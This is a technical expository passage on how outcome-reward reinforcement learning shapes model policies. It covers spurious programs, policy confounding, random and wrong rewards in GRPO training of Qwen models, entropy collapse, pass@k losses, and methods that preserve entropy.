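Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the problem in language tasks well before the current reasoning models. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to translate instructions into short programs. The training data contained the scene before and after each instruction, but not the program that connected them. A program earned reward if it produced the right final scene.

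In one task, the instruction is to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. The correct program finds the person in a yellow hat and the person in a blue shirt, then moves the first to the left of the second. Another program moves the person in a red shirt to position 1. In this scene, the man in the yellow hat is also wearing a red shirt, and position 1 is the spot to the left of the woman. The second program therefore earns full reward too, and a model that learns from it will associate "yellow hat" with red shirts. Researchers call such programs spurious. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) gives a simpler example, in which a program finds where a person died by looking up where they were born. Its answer is correct for anyone who died in their birthplace.

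Guu and colleagues found that an average of at least 1,600 programs per example gave the right output, and almost all of them were spurious, meaning they didn't express what the instruction meant. There were so many because a program can pick out a person by hat, shirt or position, so the number of possible programs multiplies with every step.

Two feedback loops favor spurious programs. The first comes from exploration. A model finds programs by trying those to which it already assigns high probability, so a correct program with a low probability goes untried, earns no reward and stays improbable. Short programs have an advantage because each additional choice lowers a program's probability. In an example from Guu and colleagues, a short spurious program starts out about 100 times as probable as the longer correct one.

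The other loop would operate even if the model tried every program. Training to maximize expected reward changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_z p(z)\,R(z)\,\nabla \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of program $z$, $R(z)$ is 1 if its output is right and 0 otherwise, and $\nabla \log p(z)$ is the direction that makes $z$ more probable. The factor $p(z)$ weights each program by its current probability. If the spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the update and the correct program gets 1%, although both earned the same reward. This is how a tie between two strategies grows into a lead for the one that starts ahead.

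Guu and colleagues countered each loop separately. For exploration, they modified beam search, which builds programs step by step and keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial programs at each step. Their version sometimes keeps a randomly chosen partial program instead. This lets the search still explore other programs when one has nearly all the probability, whereas ordinary sampling would mostly keep drawing that one.

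For the gradient they replaced the weights. Let $q(z)$ be a program's share of the probability among all the programs found that gave the right output. The new weight is

$$q_\beta(z) = \frac{q(z)^\beta}{\sum_{z'} q(z')^\beta}$$

The two programs above still split the update 99 to 1 when $\beta = 1$, but they split it about 76 to 24 when $\beta = 0.25$ and evenly when $\beta = 0$.

The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the final scene was correct after five instructions. REINFORCE is a classic reinforcement learning algorithm. The method in the middle column uses beam search to maximize the probability of the correct output, a goal closely related to maximizing expected reward.

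| Task | REINFORCE | Ordinary beam search | Randomized search and more even update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 33.9 | 32.5 | 46.2 |
| Alchemy | 44.6 | 47.3 | 52.9 |
| Tangrams | 37.3 | 32.2 | 37.1 |

The gain was largest on Scene, the task with the people in hats and shirts. There was no gain over REINFORCE on Tangrams, where a program can refer to an object only by its position and so has fewer ways to be right by accident. In a separate comparison, making the update even by lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0 raised accuracy on Scene from 33.5% to 42.4% but lowered it on Tangrams from 34.3% to 23.5%. Ignoring the model's existing probabilities helps while they are arbitrary and hurts once they mostly favor the right programs.

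In one training example, the instruction concerned a man in a purple shirt and a red hat. The model trained with ordinary beam search put 88.7% of its probability on a program that moves the second person to position 2, which happened to work. The model trained with the new method put 12% on its most probable program, which was correct, and spread much of the rest over other programs that also earned reward. The first model had the higher expected reward on this example, so monitoring the reward would not have exposed the problem. In testing, the first model referred to people only by position and never by what they wore.

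Other examples can correct such errors. Guu and colleagues explain that if many instructions mention a yellow hat, the correct programs all push the model toward the same reading of the phrase, while the spurious ones differ from scene to scene and may cancel out. This was evidently not enough in their experiments, but their models started from random parameters, with no information about what "yellow hat" means. A pretrained language model already has that information, so the correct program would probably not start out so much less likely than the spurious ones.

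### A routine that makes its own coincidence

In the hat example, the coincidence was already in the scene, but an agent can also create one by settling into a routine. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

Their main example is a small maze. The agent starts at the left end, where it sees either a green or a purple signal, and has to reach the goal of the same color at the right end. The reward is +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its own location, but it sees the signal only in the starting cell and has to remember it.

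Early in training the agent wanders, so its location doesn't indicate which signal it saw. Then it learns the fastest routes, along the upper row after a green signal and along the lower row after a purple one. After that, an agent in the upper row must have seen green. It can forget the signal, go by its location alone and still reach the correct goal every time.

To test whether agents had done this, Suau and colleagues put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that slides the agent from the upper row to the lower one, or the reverse. The signal, goals and rewards stayed the same, so an agent that remembered the signal would walk to the correct goal from the other row. The agents trained with PPO could no longer pick the correct goal. Their scores on the icy maze had at first risen along with their scores on the ordinary one, then fallen as they committed to their routes.

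The researchers also swapped green for purple in the agent's memory, left everything else the same, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap changed them a great deal in the upper right corner, close to the goals. By 100,000 steps, it had no effect there and changed them only in the starting cell.

The agent had learned the right rule, but further training on successful attempts replaced it with a worse one. The agent's own habits had made some information redundant, so using that information no longer increased reward. None of the successes was lucky, and the scoring had no flaw. Of the experiments with a known right answer, this one comes closest to showing success itself produce a false assumption ("upper row means green").

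Varied experience prevented the problem in this maze. DQN, which also learns from stored attempts by earlier versions of the agent, coped with the ice when it stored the last 100,000 steps but did worse when it stored only 10,000. PPO also coped when random moves replaced a fifth of the agent's actions, though the same noise did not help in another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door. GRPO, like PPO, learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, so it is one of the more vulnerable algorithms. Suau and colleagues explicitly leave open how often the problem occurs outside such tiny mazes.

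### A puzzle world with an exact prior

In the maze, the correct goal is certain for an agent that remembers the signal. In most real tasks a failure is ambiguous, so an observer needs to know how much doubt the evidence justified before calling a model stubborn. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built their locked chest for this purpose.

The chest is one of 39 kinds of obstacle in a text game, and the researchers used nine of these kinds for their tests. Each kind has a tool that normally removes it. For example, a torch melts an ice wall. A second tool lies next to every obstacle, such as the hammer beside the chest. The usual tool works 80% of the time unless the rule has changed, in which case only the second tool works. A failed attempt returns the word "nothing" whether or not the rule has changed.

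Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, most of them with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million games by a scripted player. They therefore knew everything the models had seen. The scripted player tries the key first and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If a fraction $\nu$ of locks have changed, its belief that this lock is one of them after $k$ failures of the key is

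$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

where 0.2 is the chance that the key fails on a normal lock. With $\nu = 0.05$, the belief rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, to 57% after two and to 87% after three.

The belief determines the best action. If only one attempt remains, the key succeeds with probability $0.8\,(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the hammer is better once $\pi$ exceeds $0.8/1.8$, or about 0.44. After one failure, the key is still better, with a 63% chance of success against 21% for the hammer. The hammer becomes better only after the second failure.

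The scripted player hedges by switching tools with a probability equal to its belief, rather than always taking the better tool. After two failures, it picks up the hammer 57% of the time. This strategy wins about 47% of such games, while always using the hammer would win 57%. Committing fully to an action therefore earns more reward, even when the evidence only slightly favors it.

The models learned to hedge almost exactly as the player did. Then the researchers trained them with GRPO, rewarding them for leaving the room within a step limit, and measured the probability of choosing the hammer over the key:

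| Changed locks | Failures so far | Bayesian belief | Before training | After training | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | hammer |

After training, the models used the hammer less only where the key was the better bet, which is why Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues call them decisive. Because the key worked in most rewarded games, training might have been expected to make the models stubborn, in which case they would have used the hammer less in all three rows. The pattern held for all six combinations of reward and group size tested. On new puzzles, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy.

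The models became more decisive with training, but less well calibrated. Before training, the probability that a model chose the hammer differed from the chance that the lock had changed by less than two percentage points on average, for obstacles that were common in the training games. After training, it was too low in the first row of the table and too high in the other two. The reward depended only on choosing the better tool, so models gained nothing by matching their probabilities to the odds. Because the experiment measured only choices, it does not show whether the models lost their estimate of the odds or just stopped acting on it.

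### When the better action is rare

The models in the table had seen many well-timed switches from the key to the hammer before reinforcement learning began. To make such switches rarer, the researchers replaced most of the scripted games with games by a player who keeps trying the key until it has failed four times. Depending on the mixture, the hammer was chosen after two failures as often as 1 time in 23 or as rarely as 1 time in 23,000. The locks and rewards did not change, so the hammer was still the better choice after two failures.

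At the most favorable level, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. At levels of 1 in 232 and below, none of the 90 runs did, and training made switching even rarer, so these runs alone would make the models seem stubborn.

Of 210 runs at all levels, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine tested obstacles, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them. The models in the successful runs had apparently learned a general skill, to try the other tool when the usual one fails. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool on one particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The bandit equations can't produce this effect because they keep a separate score for each action, whereas a language model can apply a correction learned on one task to others.

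Whether a run succeeds depends largely on chance, but its odds are predictable from the starting model. GRPO can push a model toward the hammer only through a group in which at least one attempt switches and wins. The expected number of such groups is

$$D = \sum_i r\left(1 - (1-q_i)^N\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the starting model's chance of switching in time and winning in one attempt at problem $i$, $N$ is the number of attempts in a group, and $r$ is the number of times the problem comes up. In 400 runs, about 35 expected successful groups gave even odds of learning to switch. About 10 gave odds of one in ten, and about 80 gave nine in ten.

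The number of groups matters because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when attempts were in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. The larger groups cover just 400 problems, and with 5% of locks changed, the hammer can work on only about 20 of them. With those 400 problems presented eight times each, all 10 runs learned to switch.

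The count also shows that runs that fail to learn to switch may only need more training. At the 1-in-232 level, every run had failed with the original training budget. When the researchers increased that budget four- and eightfold, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, close to the 15.1 that the formula had predicted. By the same formula, a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer.

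This experiment offers evidence for both sides of the debate. Outcome reward did not lock the models into the familiar tool as long as they sometimes succeeded with the alternative. Most failures were also temporary, since the models learned to switch in 21 of 30 failed runs when training continued. But when successes with the alternative were too rare, the same algorithm, with the same reward for the same chest, made the models rely more on the familiar tool. Whether training entrenches a strategy therefore depends on how often the starting model succeeds with a better one and how long training lasts. Near the threshold, a single run is weak evidence, because the same setup with a different random seed may have the opposite result.

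The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate, for example, required two to three times as many successful groups. The game also makes learning easier than real tasks do. It lists the valid actions at every step, and each obstacle has exactly two candidate tools, so the better action is always among those listed. All the obstacles follow the same pattern, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suspect is why the model in each run learns to switch for all of them or for none. The models' vocabulary consists of 108 words for rooms and tools, which can't express confidence, so the experiment doesn't test stated confidence. Artificial worlds like this one can show that a mechanism exists and when it operates, but not how often ordinary training meets those conditions.

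As a first step toward a more realistic test, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues presented the same decisions in plain English to four versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The versions ranged from the pretrained model to the finished assistant. After one failure, the finished assistant switched tools 95% of the time when the usual pairing was only weakly familiar from pretraining and 74% of the time when it was strongly familiar. The later versions switched more readily than the pretrained one, but their training also included example answers and pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the difference may not come from outcome reward. The researchers also could not run their own reinforcement learning on the model, which won only 60% of the normal games, mostly because it kept replying with actions that the game did not allow.

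## Training on random and wrong rewards

Skinner fed his pigeons on a timer, whatever they did. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did much the same with language models by replacing the checker with a coin toss. Each attempt had an even chance of earning a reward of 1, regardless of its answer.

A coin-flip reward doesn't depend on the attempt, so every strategy earns 0.5 on average and every attempt has an expected advantage of zero. The expected policy gradient, the average push that training gives the model, is therefore zero. This holds even if most of the model's answers are right, because most of the rewarded answers and most of the penalized ones will then be right, and their effects cancel on average.

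If a model nevertheless changes in the same way across runs, the cause must be how the algorithm acts on that model. Changes that differ between runs may be sampling noise. Noise alone can strengthen a habit in a single run, as it does in the linear reward-inaction learner, but it doesn't shift the average over many runs.

### Gains from a coin toss

Shao and colleagues ran GRPO for 300 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba trained for mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before the GRPO training.

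| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve when rewarded at random or for wrong answers, and some got worse. Qwen's gains were smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the model. Rewards other than the one for correct answers changed its score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

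Before training, 65% of Qwen's answers included Python code, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 61% of the time and answers without it 28%. (One table in the paper gives 35% for answers without code, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, the extra code would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for a little under half of the observed gain.

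Code use seems to cause part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

### How clipping can favor likely outputs

GRPO usually makes several updates with the same batch of attempts. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote those attempts, so the algorithm limits how much further they can change it. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the current probability to the probability when the model sampled the attempt, and it maximizes

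$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the attempt's advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer limit. A token from a rewarded attempt therefore gets no further push upward once its probability has risen by 20%. A token from a penalized attempt gets no further push downward once its probability has fallen by 20%.

With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes above 1.2 and the downward pushes below 0.8, so the average push there moves the ratio back toward that range.

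An example from Shao and colleagues shows why this favors likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so training never pushes it down for exceeding that limit. It can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, and then training pushes it up on average. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of just 0.024, so if chance makes it slightly more likely, training soon pushes it back down.

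Unlikely tokens also benefit from the lower limit (0.016 in this example), so the net effect isn't obvious. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the two limits separately. Under random rewards, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. In the paper's experiments with both limits at the usual 20%, the upper limit had the larger effect, and entropy fell.

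This effect depends on the model already strongly favoring particular tokens. Before reinforcement learning, one small Qwen model assigned at least 90% of the probability to a single token at 78% of positions. When Park and colleagues started from an untrained network, which doesn't favor any tokens, entropy stayed roughly constant.

On this account, random rewards strengthened Qwen's tendency to write code because that was already its usual approach. In Shao and colleagues' runs, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it. Their 2025 abstract left the exact mechanism to future work, but they made clipping the main explanation when they revised the paper in February 2026.

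### The dispute over accuracy

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the gains from random rewards to the algorithm, but they doubt that the gains are reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. Its accuracy stayed flat under RLoo and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient more closely, but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a bandit problem with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not.

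In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose with clipping off and sometimes fell with it on. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

That calculation is less decisive than the runs because it compares the sizes of the two parts, not their average directions. The larger part should mostly cancel under random rewards, while a small bias could add up over hundreds of updates. Shao and colleagues, too, found that some runs without clipping reached high accuracy, though others got worse.

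Clipping may explain the narrowing of the policy better than it explains the gains in accuracy. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases.

They attribute the gains to the strength of the model. If most of its attempts are right, random rewards reinforce few wrong ones. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model did gain from random rewards, while a smaller Qwen-Math model did not achieve similar gains. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines several surprising results, including the claim that rewards need not be very accurate, and reaches a related conclusion that many of them appear only where the model could already solve the tasks in several attempts before training. Ordinary training with correct rewards also works on harder tasks.

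Some of Qwen's strength may come from memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, neither model completed any. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which training with correct rewards produced steady gains but training with random rewards did not.

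They also found that the untrained Qwen model scores much better without its chat template, the markers that normally format a conversation. Much of the apparent gain from training only made up for the lower scores caused by the template.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the network. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which would also happen if the model had genuinely learned to solve it.

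Memory can't explain every gain from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They applied random rewards to successive versions of OLMo-2-7B that its developers saved during training. Early versions barely changed. One later version, saved soon after the developers switched to more selective training data, started at 13.5% accuracy, and four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. But results were erratic across twelve versions from that stage, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

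Mao and colleagues also trained two versions on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, whichever version had written the attempts. The number of wrong answers that happen to earn reward therefore can't be the whole explanation either.

Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can't learn how to solve problems from meaningless questions, so training must have changed how it used abilities it already had. They allow that the change may be superficial, such as producing correct answers more reliably.

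Gupta and Joshi consider the explanation unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Rewarding the model's own mistakes

Unlike a coin toss, a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time, much as a flawed checker does. Shao and colleagues took the untrained model's most common answer to each problem, kept the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating it. Accuracy rose by 24.1 points, and they suggested two reasons. Many of the wrong answers were close to the correct ones, so the reasoning behind them may have been largely sound. The model also had to present its answer in a readable form to get a reward.

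Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a simpler reason: at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker sometimes marked correct answers wrong because they were written in a different form. Zhu and Kang removed these cases and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. The model scored 9 points lower than a copy trained on correct answers and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

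The model's choices also narrowed, and its entropy during training was on average 9% lower than that of the copy trained on correct answers. It did slightly better than the untrained model when given one attempt per problem, but up to 6 points worse when given several attempts, of which only one had to be right. Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model easily earns rewards for mistakes it already favors and stops exploring alternatives.

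The model earned about 2.5 times as much reward as the copy trained on correct answers, but this is weak evidence for the loop, because the wrong answers were already the ones the model was most likely to give. The loss of correct alternatives is stronger evidence. One would expect it if training had entrenched the mistakes, although Zhu and Kang did not track the probability of each wrong answer separately.

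A wrong label can reinforce a mistake only if the model sometimes makes that mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the model can produce from those it can't. If no attempt matches the label, the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO.

Chance matches may do more damage when they are rare. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key, the model ended up less accurate than before training. One possible cause is that a rare match receives a larger advantage. In their groups of 16, a lone success gets about 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds.

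### Habits that harden without success

Park and colleagues found that entropy fell under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, even though Shao and colleagues had seen clear accuracy gains only in Qwen. A model can therefore become more likely to repeat what it already tends to do without any real success behind the change. This is confidence in the sense of a concentrated policy, but it doesn't show that the model would state more confidence in its answers or hold a false belief more firmly.

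The strengthened habit happened to be useful in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but an OLMo model tested by Shao and colleagues had a similar habit that was not useful. Before reinforcement learning, the OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, although only 21% of its answers with code were right, compared with 40% of those without. Rewarding correct answers made it write less code, but random rewards did not.

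Correct rewards eventually weakened the habit in Qwen too. Its use of code rose sharply at first, then declined as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Rewarding correct answers can apparently undo a habit that the algorithm would otherwise preserve, at least while the model still tries the alternative.

GRPO with its usual clipping can strengthen strategies the model already uses often, even when the reward is random. So when a strategy spreads under a flawed reward, the flaw may have little to do with it, as with the pigeons' pecking. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with random or wrong rewards as a control.

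## Measurements of how far training narrows a model's choices

Training with correct rewards also narrows a model's policy, often until its average entropy is close to zero. For a policy that chooses among strategies with probabilities $p_i$, entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

measured in nats. Suppose a model simplifies fractions by striking out the shared digit in 50% of its attempts, by dividing in 30% and by guessing in 20%. Its entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats. If training changes the shares to 90%, 7% and 3%, entropy falls to 0.39. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of strategies, which falls from 2.8 to 1.5. The formula contains only the shares, so the entropy would be the same if dividing had ended up with the 90%.

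A language model has too many possible answers to list, so most studies compute the entropy of each next-token choice and average it over all the tokens in a batch of attempts.

### A fast fall and a predictable curve

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models from four families on math and programming, without any measures to preserve entropy. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling toward zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

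Accuracy and entropy followed a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and its training data. Under this equation, accuracy rises as entropy falls and reaches its ceiling, $b - a$, when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 steps of training to predict the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about one percentage point.

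Entropy and accuracy would change together as training progresses even if neither affected the other, so the curve doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain or that running out of it causes the ceiling. When Cui and colleagues later held entropy at different levels, they saw no relationship between the level and accuracy. They also note that experiments with other models, or with training data not generated by the current policy, have produced different entropy patterns. Chen and colleagues point to conflicting results in other work, including accuracy gains from training that deliberately minimized entropy.

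### Why entropy falls

For a softmax policy, a small policy gradient update changes entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi(a)$ the probability of action $a$ and $A(a)$ its advantage. The covariance is positive when the likelier actions tend to have the higher advantages, and entropy then falls. With the shares of 50%, 30% and 20% from the fraction example, the formula gives:

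| Strategies that earn reward | Covariance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Striking out digits (50%) | +0.062 | falls |
| Striking out digits and dividing (80%) | +0.032 | falls |
| Guessing (20%) | −0.032 | rises |

Reinforcing a coincidental strategy lowers entropy if the strategy is already common, but raises it at first if the strategy is rare. In a choice between two strategies, entropy rises until the initially rare one accounts for half of all attempts, so monitoring only for falling entropy would miss the strategy's growth up to that point.

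In experiments by Cui and colleagues, the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was largest at the start and on problems the model found easy. They take this as a sign that the model's early confidence was well calibrated, since the answers it favored were mostly those that earned reward. If so, much of the early narrowing was justified, at least by the checker's standard.

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested the approximation on 44 pairs of successive saved versions of their models. It predicted the direction of the change in entropy for 42 of the pairs, and its median error in predicting the size of the change was 12.7%.

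Clipping can narrow a policy under random rewards, but entropy can also collapse without it. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight updates per batch and with only one, a setting in which no token ever reaches a clipping limit. Both times, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

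The fall in entropy also makes further falls more likely. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *STARE* that entropy rises when an unlikely token earns reward. As the policy narrows, it samples fewer unlikely tokens, so fewer updates raise entropy.

### When the untrained model catches up

Pass@k measures whether the model can still find a correct answer in $k$ attempts. This makes it a better guide than entropy, which doesn't show whether the lost alternatives were worth keeping. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

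Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. With 64 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second only 0.1% of the time. Its average accuracy has risen from 10% to 45%, but its average pass@64 has fallen from 99.9% to 53%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of math problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes models better at finding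 solutions they could already produce, but leaves them unable to solve some problems they previously could.

Other experiments show a smaller and less consistent loss. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave it 256 attempts per problem. It scored 95.5% on the MATH test problems, below the untrained model's 96.9%. On AIME 2025 it scored 50.0%, above the untrained model's 46.7% by one problem out of 30. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods using 64 attempts. Four of the six scored slightly above the untrained model with a 3-billion-parameter model, but none did with a 7-billion-parameter model.

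A fall in pass@k is good evidence that a model has lost correct answers, although pass@k also counts correct answers reached by unsound reasoning. The fall doesn't show what replaced those answers, because a model that always makes the same mistake can have the same pass@k as one that makes a different mistake every time.

### Removing errors and losing solutions

Yu and colleagues argue that average entropy is a poor guide because it combines changes that should be welcome with changes that shouldn't. They separate the two by dividing attempts according to whether they earned reward:

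$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_+ H(Y \mid R{=}1) + p_- H(Y \mid R{=}0)$$

Here $Y$ is the complete attempt, $R$ is its reward, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of success and failure. The first term measures uncertainty about whether an attempt will succeed, the second measures the variety among successes, and the third measures the variety among failures.

Suppose a model uses two correct methods, each in 25% of its attempts, and makes ten different errors, each in 5%. The entropy of this distribution is 2.19 nats. Training could remove every error and leave the two methods equally common. It could also remove one method, raise the other to 87%, and leave the ten errors to split the remaining 13% equally. Entropy falls to 0.69 nats in both cases, but only the second model has lost a correct method.

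To measure such losses, Yu and colleagues grouped successful attempts by their main solution method, leaving out those whose reasoning a judge model considered invalid. They then compared the effective number of methods before and after training. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, in percent:

| Training | Accuracy with one attempt | Pass@64 | Correct methods retained |
|---|---|---|---|
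| None | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

All the trained models lost some variety, but none came close to relying on a single method. Training with GTPO, a variant of GRPO, drove entropy close to zero early on but preserved 86% of the original variety.

GTPO also had the lowest pass@64 and retained the fewest methods at both model sizes, so extremely low entropy accompanied a loss of alternatives. The relationship was weaker elsewhere. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies, but it retained more correct methods than GRPO (96.0% against 94.2%) and had the highest average accuracy. Retention tracked pass@64 more closely than it tracked entropy, but that comparison covers only six training methods at one model size and five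 at the other. Yu and colleagues ran each training method once, on 8,000 problems and with one model family, so small differences between training methods may be due to chance.

Failed attempts also had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. The difference remained clear in 10 of them in comparisons between attempts at the same questions. Average entropy will therefore fall as failures become rarer, even if the successful attempts stay just as varied. The result also suggests that a model's uncertainty gives some indication of whether it will succeed. But an unsound attempt that earns reward counts as a success here. The full framework has a separate term for such attempts, but the reported results don't show it separately.

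Averaging entropy over tokens can also hide how much whole solutions vary. A solution of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.01 nats per token has a total entropy of 10 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 22,000 equally likely texts. These texts might differ only in wording or might use different methods. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) proves that the covariance formula can be split between two groups of tokens, such as scaffolding and content. Changes in entropy can come from either group or from a shift between them. In ProRL, token entropy rose while the final answers became less varied.

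### Methods that keep entropy up

The traditional way to keep a policy from narrowing is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. Cui and colleagues found that small bonuses had little effect and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate bonus kept entropy stable but didn't make the model more accurate than other methods did. Such a bonus mostly adds randomness, because it favors unlikely tokens whether or not they have ever contributed to a success.

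Asymmetric clipping raises the upper clipping limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens in successful attempts can gain more probability before clipping stops the increase. Xu and colleagues found that updates that hit the upper limit tended to be ones that would have raised entropy, while those that hit the lower limit tended to be ones that would have lowered it. In tests with correct rewards, Park and colleagues found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

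Cui and colleagues proposed two alternatives that act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. They intervene on at most 0.2% of tokens, and KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did. The table gives average accuracy on seven math benchmarks, in percent:

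| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

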